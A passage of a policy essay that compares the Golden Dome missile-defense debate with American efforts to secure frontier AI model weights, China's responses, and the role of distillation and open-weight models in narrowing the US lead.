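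The Pentagon has started with a smaller system. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the program, gave the first public outline in September 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) summarizes it. The Pentagon intends to connect existing defenses by 2028 to protect against states like North Korea and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on American leaders, and to add newer technology, such as beam weapons, by 2035.

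Protecting leaders from a surprise attack is one of the less threatening uses of missile defense. Wohlstetter listed receiving the order to retaliate among the tasks of a retaliatory force, and the 1972 treaty let each country defend its capital. Russia would have little reason to object if the Golden Dome stopped at the first stage. But the Pentagon is also working on weapons for the second stage, of which interceptors in orbit are the most disputed.

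#### Why interceptors in orbit must number in the thousands

A space-based interceptor is a satellite that rams a missile during its boost phase. The idea resembles Brilliant Pebbles, a project that grew out of SDI. Satellites cannot hover over a missile field, so at any moment most of them are over other parts of the world.

The number of orbiting interceptors needed depends mainly on how long each has to reach its target. *The "Golden Dome"*, a presentation to the American Physical Society, gives the typical boost phase of a solid-fueled intercontinental missile as about 170 seconds. The defense probably cannot fire until 45 seconds after launch, which leaves 125 seconds. At an average speed of four kilometers per second, assumed here for illustration, an interceptor can reach a missile up to 500 kilometers away in that time. A circle of that radius covers about one part in 650 of the Earth's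 surface. If the interceptors are spread evenly, the United States therefore needs about 650 in orbit to have one within reach of a single missile, and about 6,500 for ten missiles launched together from the same place.

If the attacker shortens its missiles' boost phase to 100 seconds, each interceptor has 55 seconds to fly and a range of 220 kilometers. The area an interceptor covers shrinks with the square of its range, so the defense needs about five times as many satellites. Soviet engineers planned the same countermeasure in 1987.

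Using more careful modeling, Lair, Lewis and Stein also estimate a very large number in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). The United States would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of space-based interceptors, depending on whose missiles it wanted to stop. The satellites would gradually fall out of orbit, so it would have to keep replacing them. Cheaper rockets have weakened the old objection to putting so many satellites in orbit, since SpaceX already operates more than 10,000 communications satellites. Lair and colleagues still consider the interceptors a poor purchase because Russia and China could easily defeat them.

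Twelve contractors had passed the first of four tests by August 2026, a ground test of tasks such as sending data from sensors to interceptors. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, and each team that can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space will receive $126 million.

#### What it might cost

Published cost estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty, largely because they cover different systems. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes spending for Congress, estimated the cost of a defense that would do everything in Trump's order. Guetlein says that outside analysts do not understand his design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the Office on it. The highest figures are in *Missing the Mark* (2026), a critical report by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending.

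| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guetlein | The Pentagon's own design, over 10 years | $185 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office | A system that carries out the whole order, over 20 years | $1.2 trillion |
| Taxpayers for Common Sense | An expansive version, over 20 years | $3.6 trillion |
| An analysis cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense | A robust set of space-based interceptors alone, over 20 years | More than $6 trillion |

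Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion in a separate one-time bill and only $398 million in the regular budget. In August 2026, Guetlein warned that uncertain funding was putting the program at risk. In November, the senators who write the defense spending bill criticized the Pentagon's funding arrangement, offered another $9.4 billion through the regular budget and demanded an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Officials still expect a first working version by the summer of 2028.

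Russia and China objected to the Golden Dome long before it had a design. *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, an article from the Washington research center CSIS, quotes Moscow as calling it "very destabilizing" and Beijing as warning that it would turn "space into a war zone". It also points out that both countries had been expanding their own nuclear and space forces for years. Public protests like these, and like China's over THAAD, are easy to make, so private conversations are somewhat better evidence of what the two countries fear. The head of Harvard's main research group on nuclear weapons, who has met with Russian and Chinese specialists for decades, writes in Naked Capitalism's *Golden Dome Dangers* (2025) that these specialists have raised fears of American missile defense throughout that time.

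### The dispute over whether it is destabilizing

Lamb and Grego do not believe the Golden Dome will work, but they still consider it dangerous. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026), they explain that rivals respond to what a defense might become as well as to what it can do now. A program with an enormous budget and the stated aim of stopping every missile gives rivals reason to prepare for the possibility that it will succeed.

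Russia could respond quickest by putting more warheads on its existing missiles, which no treaty has prevented since New START expired in February 2026. Both countries could also build more gliding warheads, anti-satellite weapons, or weapons that briefly enter orbit and come down from an unexpected direction. The United States would then face more nuclear weapons than before, with no working defense against them.

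Lamb and Grego also argue that, in a crisis, a shield that worked would be worse than one that did not. The defense would have about two minutes to destroy a missile, so it would have to rely heavily on automation. According to the American Physical Society presentation, such a system might fire by mistake, and giving people longer to decide would require many more interceptors. Trump's order also calls for more ways to destroy missiles before launch. Together with a shield, these would look to a rival like preparation for a first strike.

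The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome*, also critical of the project, argues that since no effective shield is coming soon, Russian and Chinese planners would be wise not to overreact by building more weapons now. The Soviet Union behaved roughly this way in the late 1980s, when it studied countermeasures to SDI but did not build most of them. McNamara had done the opposite in 1966. Russia and China have less reason for patience than the Soviet Union had, because a treaty still restricted American defenses in the 1980s.

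Supporters of the Golden Dome reject the premise that American vulnerability keeps the peace. Ellis argues that the United States left itself open to Chinese missiles for decades, hoping China would keep its arsenal small, but that China expanded it anyway. When American leaders consider whether to defend Taiwan, China can threaten a few American cities and hope those leaders care less about the island than it does. Ellis expects an imperfect shield, but one good enough to make China doubt that a limited attack would succeed. The Office of Technology Assessment recognized a version of this benefit in 1985. Ellis thinks the United States will need interceptors in space to achieve it.

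The claim that American restraint encouraged China is the weakest part of this case. Chinese planners had seen the United States leave the treaty, install 44 interceptors and widen the system's legal purpose, and they may not have regarded any of it as restraint. Ellis's doubt that more restraint would have stopped the buildup is more convincing.

A shield able to stop 60 Chinese warheads in a coercive attack could also stop 60 that had survived an American first strike. The United States cannot build a shield that does only the first, and China has no way of knowing which use it intends. Supporters can reply that no American president would start a nuclear war relying on such a shield. That is probably true, but Chinese planners would have to trust every future president to be equally cautious.

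In *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*, Panda (2026) proposes protecting selected places instead of the whole country. This is close to the old preference for point defense. Protecting missile fields and command posts would reassure rivals more than protecting large cities.

### Why calling a defense limited has not reassured rivals

Calling the system "limited" seems to have reassured few, if any, rivals. Putin was calm in 2001, but because of Russia's missiles rather than the system's limits. Ellis, who is sympathetic to missile defense, records that Moscow and Beijing objected even to limited systems.

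Russian and Chinese suspicion turned out to be justified, at least about American intentions. Bush said in 2002 that the system was a starting point. In 2016 Congress changed the law to endorse defenses against an "increasingly complex" missile threat, without limiting them to small arsenals, although official strategy documents still relied on deterrence alone against Russia and China. Trump then extended the goal to defending against both countries by executive order. No president had to break a promise to a foreign government to make these changes, because after 2002 the limits were only American policy. Wu, the Chinese missile specialist, had worried about this kind of growth when he objected to THAAD.

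A limit on missile defense reassures a rival if the rival would still have time to respond after the limit was lifted. Suppose that China needs eight years to build and deploy enough new missiles to offset a larger American shield, and the United States needs three years to build the shield. An American promise not to build it would then do little to reassure China unless the United States also had to give five years' warning before starting. Without that warning, China would have to start building missiles while the promise still held, and Americans would see those missiles as proof that restraint had failed.

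The 1972 treaty required only six months' notice of withdrawal, but it also banned the parts of a defense that take longest to build, especially a national network of radars. A country that withdrew would therefore have needed years to build a serious defense, and the other side would have seen the work by satellite. The United States now has the radars, the satellites and a command system, so lifting a limit on interceptors would lead to a larger defense sooner.

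The expansion has been slow. The United States took thirteen years to increase its interceptors from eight to 44, and even the official schedule does not complete the Golden Dome until 2035. Technical limits and cost have restrained American missile defense more reliably than policy has. Interceptors in orbit could change this, because once a factory was producing them, the United States could add hundreds with a few months of launches, and a rival might not have time to respond.

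On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They said they were committed to "maintaining strategic stability". According to Liang, their joint statement included no steps toward limiting nuclear arsenals, though Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

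## The protection of frontier model weights and how China has responded

Missile defenses are hard to hide because satellites can photograph the radars, and foreign experts can calculate what a system might do. Outsiders see little of how a company protects its model weights, since this happens mostly inside its own buildings and networks. Much of the discussion of how well American companies protect their weights relies on a scale that RAND published in 2024.

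### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some are cheap, such as a $180 cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others are mostly for governments, such as collecting large numbers of software flaws that the software's makers have not discovered. A thief needs only one method that works, so a company can spend heavily on securing its main network and still lose the weights because somebody left a copy on a less secure server.

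A leading model's weights are easier to defend because the file runs to terabytes and almost nobody needs to read it. Customers and most employees need only the model's answers. The company can therefore keep a few copies on dedicated machines, give people access to them only through a simple program that passes questions in and answers out, and limit how fast data can leave.

Take a model whose weights fill two terabytes, on a machine whose hardware lets out at most 100 kilobytes per second. That is enough for more than 16,000 words of answers every second, but a thief would need most of a year to copy the file:

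2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 20,000,000 seconds ≈ 231 days

Some of the experts thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others expected them to fail against thieves and hinder legitimate work. A service with many millions of users has to send out far more text than this.

Limits on copying cannot protect training methods, which employees can remember. But a developer cannot recall a model's weights once stolen or leaked copies are circulating. RAND gives two examples of leading models that leaked, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

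### The five security levels

A security level grades protection by the strongest attacker it can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication and records of who used what |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked; guarded data centers |
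| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; a program to detect disloyal staff; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption that protects the weights even while chips are using them; four independent layers |
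| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A network with no outside connection; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

Levels 4 and 5 are both meant to stop governments from stealing the weights, and they differ in how high a priority the government gives the theft. A leading agency can mount more than a hundred ordinary operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If Chinese leaders made stealing one American model a top priority, level 4 would probably not be enough.

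Level 5 security is hard to combine with selling access to a model. The weights are supposed to stay on an isolated network, with limits on how much data even authorized staff can take out of the room, but a model that serves the public has to be reachable from the internet. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible". It recommended developing hardware for the purpose, and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies and that some of the work would take years.

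The experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought level 3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power. They also disagreed about how much security would hamper research. Some insisted that weights could not be safe unless the company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a drastic reduction unnecessary or impractical.

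### What companies and the US government had done by late 2026

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy that promised stronger safeguards, including better security, for more dangerous models. RAND found the following year that such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected of the leading companies, rated its security at the lowest of the five levels on its own scale.

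The companies appear to have improved since then. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, not governments. They still make mistakes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The same day, according to the article, an unauthorized group reached the model through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, because the company can cut off the intruder.

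The SL5 Task Force is preparing for security level 5, the highest level. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, one of its leaders said the group wanted American companies to have the option of level 5 within three years. Its members include decision-makers from AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a voluntary standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

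The US government has done more to control who may receive or use advanced models than to make companies guard them. In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department announced export controls on some closed weights, meaning weights the developer has not published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes these controls alongside new limits on chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule.

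On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that made it American policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Most of the order is about defending government computers and critical infrastructure. Developers can voluntarily let the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The order sets no rules for how companies store their weights.

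Ten days later the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those it employed, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to avoid breaking the order, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Later that month OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, initially released its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes.

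These orders did not make the weights any harder to steal, because a spy who copies the file does not need an account. But an engineer in Shanghai who can't use the model may not care much whether the cause is an export rule, a blocked account or an isolated network, and Chinese officials have tended to treat American restrictions as one policy.

### Criminals, investments and China

Americans give several reasons for protecting weights, and two of them have little to do with China in particular. RAND stresses misuse, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. It also acknowledges the commercial motive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen copy of such a model would have cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

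Leopold Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people. In *Situational Awareness* he wrote, "If we can't keep model weights secure, we're just building AGI for the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because China could run many copies of it and catch up immediately, even from far behind. He thought both countries would then rush to build something stronger, and neither would dare to slow down for safety.

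Aschenbrenner therefore wanted a long American lead partly to allow time to make the technology safe. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, and one or two months would leave none. He also reported a security expert's estimate that even after a crash program to protect the weights, China could probably steal them from a private company if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the risk below 10 percent.

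Anthropic set a similar target in *2028* (2026), a policy paper that names the Communist Party as the rival. It argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" if they act soon. It proposes tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, but does not discuss guarding weights against theft. The plan still depends on weight security, because a lead gained through chips would shrink quickly if China could copy the finished models.

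The RAND security level a company chooses could give a Chinese analyst a clue about which of these reasons mattered most. A company that feared only criminals could stop at level 3, whereas level 5 makes sense only against a few governments, most obviously China's. Wu and Li made a similar argument about the THAAD radar when they pointed out that a weaker one would be enough for North Korea.

The clue is less reliable than it looks. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, has since written an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, proposing a national effort to reach level 5. The essay warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If so, a criminal group might soon be able to do what only a state agency can do now, and a company might need level 4 to keep it out. Aschenbrenner also listed Russia, Iran and North Korea among the likely thieves. A state that stole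 the weights could also lose them to someone else, so keeping a model from terrorists might require keeping it from governments.

### What Chinese officials have objected to

Chinese officials have often condemned American AI policy. The most relevant statements had these causes:

| Date | Who objected | To what | Connection with protecting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Commerce and foreign ministries | Export controls on chips and some closed weights | Partial: the rule covered legal exports, not theft |
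| July 2026 | Commerce ministry | Talk of sanctions on Chinese developers accused of stealing intellectual property | None |
| September 2026 | Commerce and foreign ministries | Accusations that Chinese companies distilled American models | None |

The January 2025 statement comes closest to addressing the protection of weights. The commerce ministry complained that the new rule tightened controls on chips and "model parameters", another name for weights, and that it obstructed other countries' normal trade with China, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025). The next day China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused the United States of abusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*. Both ministries were attacking a rule about where American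 companies could send chips and models, which a company could have obeyed fully while still having poor security.

At least one part of the Chinese government studied the weight controls in detail. In May 2025 CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, published a translation of the rule's main provisions, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), saying it hoped the translation would be useful to government departments. In a matter-of-fact introductory note, the institute describes the rule as an attempt to strengthen American control over advanced chips and AI models, and gives no sign that it considered the part about weights especially threatening.

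China's commerce ministry issued the sharpest warning on September 9, 2026, after American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The ministry called the accusations groundless and said that distillation was a common technique and that American companies had used it on Chinese models. It accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly of computing power, and promised "resolute countermeasures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

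The ministry threatened that China would respond if the United States took action to suppress Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation". An American company that moved its weights to an isolated network would not meet that condition. The foreign ministry was milder the same day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, had not read the American reports and called for more cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

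The July dispute was similar. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested sanctions after Moonshot released a model said to rival the best American ones. The Next Web reported that China's commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures", and China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports a call for Washington to stop politicizing technology and trade.

Chinese scholars and commentators have also concentrated on American restrictions. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026), Xiao, of Tsinghua University, responds to a congressional report that accused China of stealing AI technology. Xiao observes that such accusations shape American policy whether or not they are fully substantiated, and that Washington increasingly treats AI competition as a matter of national security. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward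 China* (2026), Guancha's interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, describes the pressure on Chinese AI as part of a longer campaign that began with restrictions on the telecommunications company Huawei during Trump's first term.

On AI, the two ministries have complained mainly about suppression, monopoly and obstructed trade. These are serious grievances, but a government can have them without fearing an attack. The complaints about SDI and the THAAD radar, by contrast, concerned the power to retaliate.

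Reactions to Mythos came closer to military fear. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted by Anthropic, wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The Next Web described Mythos as the system Beijing feared most. A commentary in China-US Focus argued that the model had upset the world's technological balance, and called this an opportunity for China to break Western monopolies. The analyst feared what the model could do, while the commentary objected to who controlled it. Neither concern depended on how well Anthropic protected the model's weights, although a Chinese government that hoped to steal them would have had reason to care.

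### The missing reaction to weight security

No Chinese official, state newspaper or scholar is known to have objected to American companies protecting their weights from theft, though such an objection may exist in Chinese specialist writing that has attracted little attention abroad. With no direct evidence in the public record, the argument that China sees weight security as threatening has to rest on China's reactions to other things.

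China's silence about the protection of model weights is hard to interpret, because a government that denies stealing technology can't easily object to security against theft. If Chinese leaders were counting on theft to keep up, they would probably still say nothing. China could condemn THAAD freely because doing so required no embarrassing admission.

Chinese officials may also have had little to complain about so far. If American companies are at level 3, China's intelligence services can presumably still break in when they try hard enough. The work on level 5 is public, but it has produced only a draft standard and no known installation. Chinese officials may also think chips and access to American models matter more.

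China's treatment of its own models is slightly more informative than its silence. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Chinese companies had also begun to keep some of their best weights private after years of publishing them.

ChinaTalk attributes both steps to the companies' need to make money and the security services' desire to keep powerful hacking tools from spreading, though the steps might look like a response to American secrecy. Americans give much the same reasons for guarding their own models. If each government comes to see such precautions as normal, neither need feel threatened by the other's.

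### A rival named openly

The United States and South Korea said the THAAD battery was aimed only at North Korea, and analysts argued for years about whether China should believe them. On AI, some Americans have stated their aims toward China openly. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both name the Chinese Communist Party as the rival and want the United States to stay well ahead of it.

In *2028*, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". It expects a large lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade, strategic competition and the rules for AI. It also hopes for peaceful relations and supports safety talks with Chinese experts. None of this is a plan for attack, but a Chinese official could still reasonably conclude that the lead was meant to make China accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

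One of Anthropic's arguments would reinforce that conclusion. The company warns that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. Chinese planners can apply the same reasoning to the American company that built it.

The promise about THAAD came from two governments, while the plainest statements about AI come from a company and a private essayist. Trump's order of June 2026 is vaguer, and the White House speaks of "global AI dominance" and of theft by adversaries without mentioning China. Anthropic is also a poor guide to official thinking, since it was fighting the Pentagon in court over how the military could use its models. But Chinese officials might not give much weight to the distinction between company and government. They had watched the commerce secretary cut off Anthropic's foreign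 users with a single letter, so they had reason to think the government could take control of a company's lead whenever it wanted.

Naming the rival does have one practical advantage. The two countries that would have to reassure each other about AI are already talking, whereas the THAAD dispute depended on North Korea, which took no part in it. According to Xinhua, the two countries' leaders have agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The first such meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, was not encouraging. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* says that the Americans concentrated on the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese on American restrictions.

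## Distillation and other cheap ways around protected weights

Soviet engineers found that defeating an American missile shield would cost far less than building one of their own. The closest thing in AI to this asymmetric response is distillation, in which Chinese AI companies train their own models on an American model's answers. Better security for the weights does nothing to hinder distillation, because it doesn't require copying them.

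### How one model learns from another

The developer of a weaker model (the student) sends many questions and tasks to a stronger model (the teacher) and keeps the good answers. The developer then gradually adjusts the student's weights to make the student more likely to give the same answers. After enough examples, the student also improves on similar questions it has never seen, though its weights may look nothing like the teacher's.

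Good answers are valuable because they are expensive to produce. American companies pay experts in mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues that American companies are in effect distilling from people, while Chinese companies distill from American models because it is much cheaper.

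*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, explains that the teacher can also clean errors out of a student's training data. It can grade the student's attempts at tasks that no simple program can check, such as rewriting a large piece of software in another programming language.

An answer holds much less information than the model that produced it. Before a model writes a word, it gives every possible next word a probability. In the original form of distillation, which researchers described in 2015, the student model learned to match all of the teacher's probabilities. A customer sees only the word the teacher chose. If the teacher gave one word 60 percent and another 30 percent, and chose the first, the student learns only that the first word appeared. Many American developers also hide the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer, which would be the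 most useful part to imitate.

Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, the stage of training that now produces many of the largest gains. The student tries a hard problem many times, a program checks the results, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor whatever led to success. The student has to generate these attempts itself. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating them takes most of the computing power in this stage, so the developer still needs many chips. He adds that a strong teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

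Distilled answers do help reinforcement learning get started. Reinforcement learning has no successes to build on if the student model never solves a problem, and imitating a teacher model can improve the student until it sometimes does. The Zyphra researcher considers this useful but not essential. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model by reinforcement learning alone, which worked, though less efficiently.

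### The American accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of querying its Claude models more than 16 million times, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Lambert assumed that each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Olmo 3, an American model, used about 20 billion tokens in the stage of training where a model learns to imitate good answers.

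In a White House memorandum on April 23, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract abilities from American models, according to AP (2026). Kratsios also conceded that the resulting models lack the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The worry was that they could match American models on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that their makers could remove the safeguards.

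A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but thinks its definition of the offense is too broad because it relies on companies' terms of service. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill.

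The most detailed accusation came on September 8, 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, though their summary does not estimate how much faster.

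DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), but the Chinese government denied the charge. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee joked in reply that the company must have trained a new leading model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 came out on July 15. The gap may have been somewhat longer, because Anthropic had customers for Fable before it suspended the model in June. A few weeks would be enough to add Fable's answers to the last stages of training, but hardly enough to build K3 from them.

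The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) makes the same point about timing and adds that American companies distill Chinese models. For example, according to Fortune (2026), the American company Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate training data for its Inkling model.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

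CNAS argues that capable companies in a cutthroat market would not go to this much trouble if distillation didn't help them. That is surely right, but it shows only that the answers are worth more to the companies than they cost, and the benefit could still be small. CNAS acknowledges that nobody can measure the effect directly, because that would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

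Test scores do not settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and trail further behind on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern if technical skills are easier to copy, but developers could also produce it by concentrating on the skills customers pay for.

DeepSeek is the hardest case for the agencies' claim. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that DeepSeek made about one percent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, yet builds some of China's most powerful models. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and the agencies also accuse DeepSeek of using models from three other American companies. Several of the models the agencies list as having helped train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, came out after R1's first release in January 2025, so they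 could have improved only later versions.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants sanctions on companies that commit large-scale fraud to get access, but thinks stopping them would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own changes to reinforcement learning.

The disagreement is partly about what Chinese companies would do without answers from American models. CNAS notes that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is relatively undeveloped, and infers that Chinese developers depend on distillation instead. The Zyphra researcher replies that China has plenty of experts and could build such an industry quickly if it had to. Interconnected, an investor's newsletter, predicts that a cutoff would hurt small independent companies most, because the large technology groups have their own data.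 Zyphra also distills, so its researcher has a reason to downplay the practice, while Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasize it.

On this evidence, distillation saves Chinese companies money and some time, but the agencies have not shown in public that it is central to the companies' work. Distillation also does not set a limit on how far they can go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China could "never get ahead" because it distills American models. Lambert offers a counterexample from Anthropic, whose smaller Sonnet model had probably learned a good deal from the larger Opus and was for a time better than it. Lambert considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese model will overtake the American model it learned from.

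### The comparison with the Soviet countermeasures

Podvig put the cost of Soviet countermeasures at no more than five percent of the cost of a Soviet SDI. A rough figure for distillation is possible. Fortune gives Fable's price as $50 per million tokens of output. At that price, the upper estimate for the exchanges Anthropic detected comes to:

400,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $20 million

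CNAS says training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the answers would cost at most a tenth of that. But the two percentages measure different things. The Soviet countermeasures would have let Moscow do without its own SDI, whereas a company that distills must still train its own model on its own chips. Catching up is therefore still expensive, though less so than without distillation.

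Distillation can also make up for some missing chips, because the American model that generates a Chinese company's training data runs on American chips. Lambert thinks Chinese companies have become good at distillation largely because American export controls leave them short of computing power.

The Soviet government approved its countermeasures in response to SDI, though some of the projects were older. Distillation, however, predates any serious protection of model weights. By 2022, American companies had forbidden competitors to train on their models' answers, and the alleged Chinese campaigns began by late 2024, the year RAND judged its highest security level impossible. McNamara ordered extra warheads because of Soviet interceptors, but Chinese companies began distilling because American models were better and chips were scarce. Distillation is therefore weak evidence of whether China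 finds weight security threatening.

The Soviet measures were also meant to defeat the shield so that the same missiles would reach the same cities, whereas distillation bypasses the protection and leaves it intact. Russia's Poseidon underwater drone is a closer parallel because interceptors cannot reach it, but it would deliver a complete warhead, while distillation gives a rival a different and usually weaker model. Stealing the weights would still be worth more, so protecting them still serves a purpose.

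Unlike a missile attack, distillation works only while the American company keeps answering the attacker's queries. The company can block suspicious customers or give them worse answers. The three agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training, in effect using decoys as a defense. Honest customers who come under suspicion could get the altered answers too. Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation is close to impossible while companies sell access to their best models, and that restricting chips would do far more.

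Trying to prevent distillation could also provoke the hostility that weight security has so far avoided. China's commerce ministry has already threatened to retaliate if the United States punishes Chinese companies over distillation, and a research center at Fudan University describes the American campaign against it as a new round of technology controls. If the United States protects the weights and then finds that rivals are learning from the models' answers, it will be tempted to restrict access to those answers too. Chinese officials may object to that more strongly than to weight security.

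### Hiring people and giving models away

Securing weights does not stop a rival from hiring a lab's engineers. The rival gets no weights this way, but it may learn which methods work and which expensive experiments to skip. Know-how also spreads through universities, long before anyone is hired. Moonshot's founder, for example, earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh, according to Fortune (2026). Preventing this would require restricting people, which is much harder to justify in an open society than restricting access to a file.

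Chinese companies have also reduced the value of an American lead by publishing the weights of strong models. Anyone can download, adapt and run these open-weight models. When Moonshot released K3, it also sold access for $15 per million tokens of output, less than a third of Fable's price. DeepSeek charged 87 cents for the same amount of output from V4. Customers who do not need the best model have little reason to pay for it, which leaves the American company with less money to train the next one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the United States might keep advancing the frontier but could not stop other countries from choosing cheaper models.

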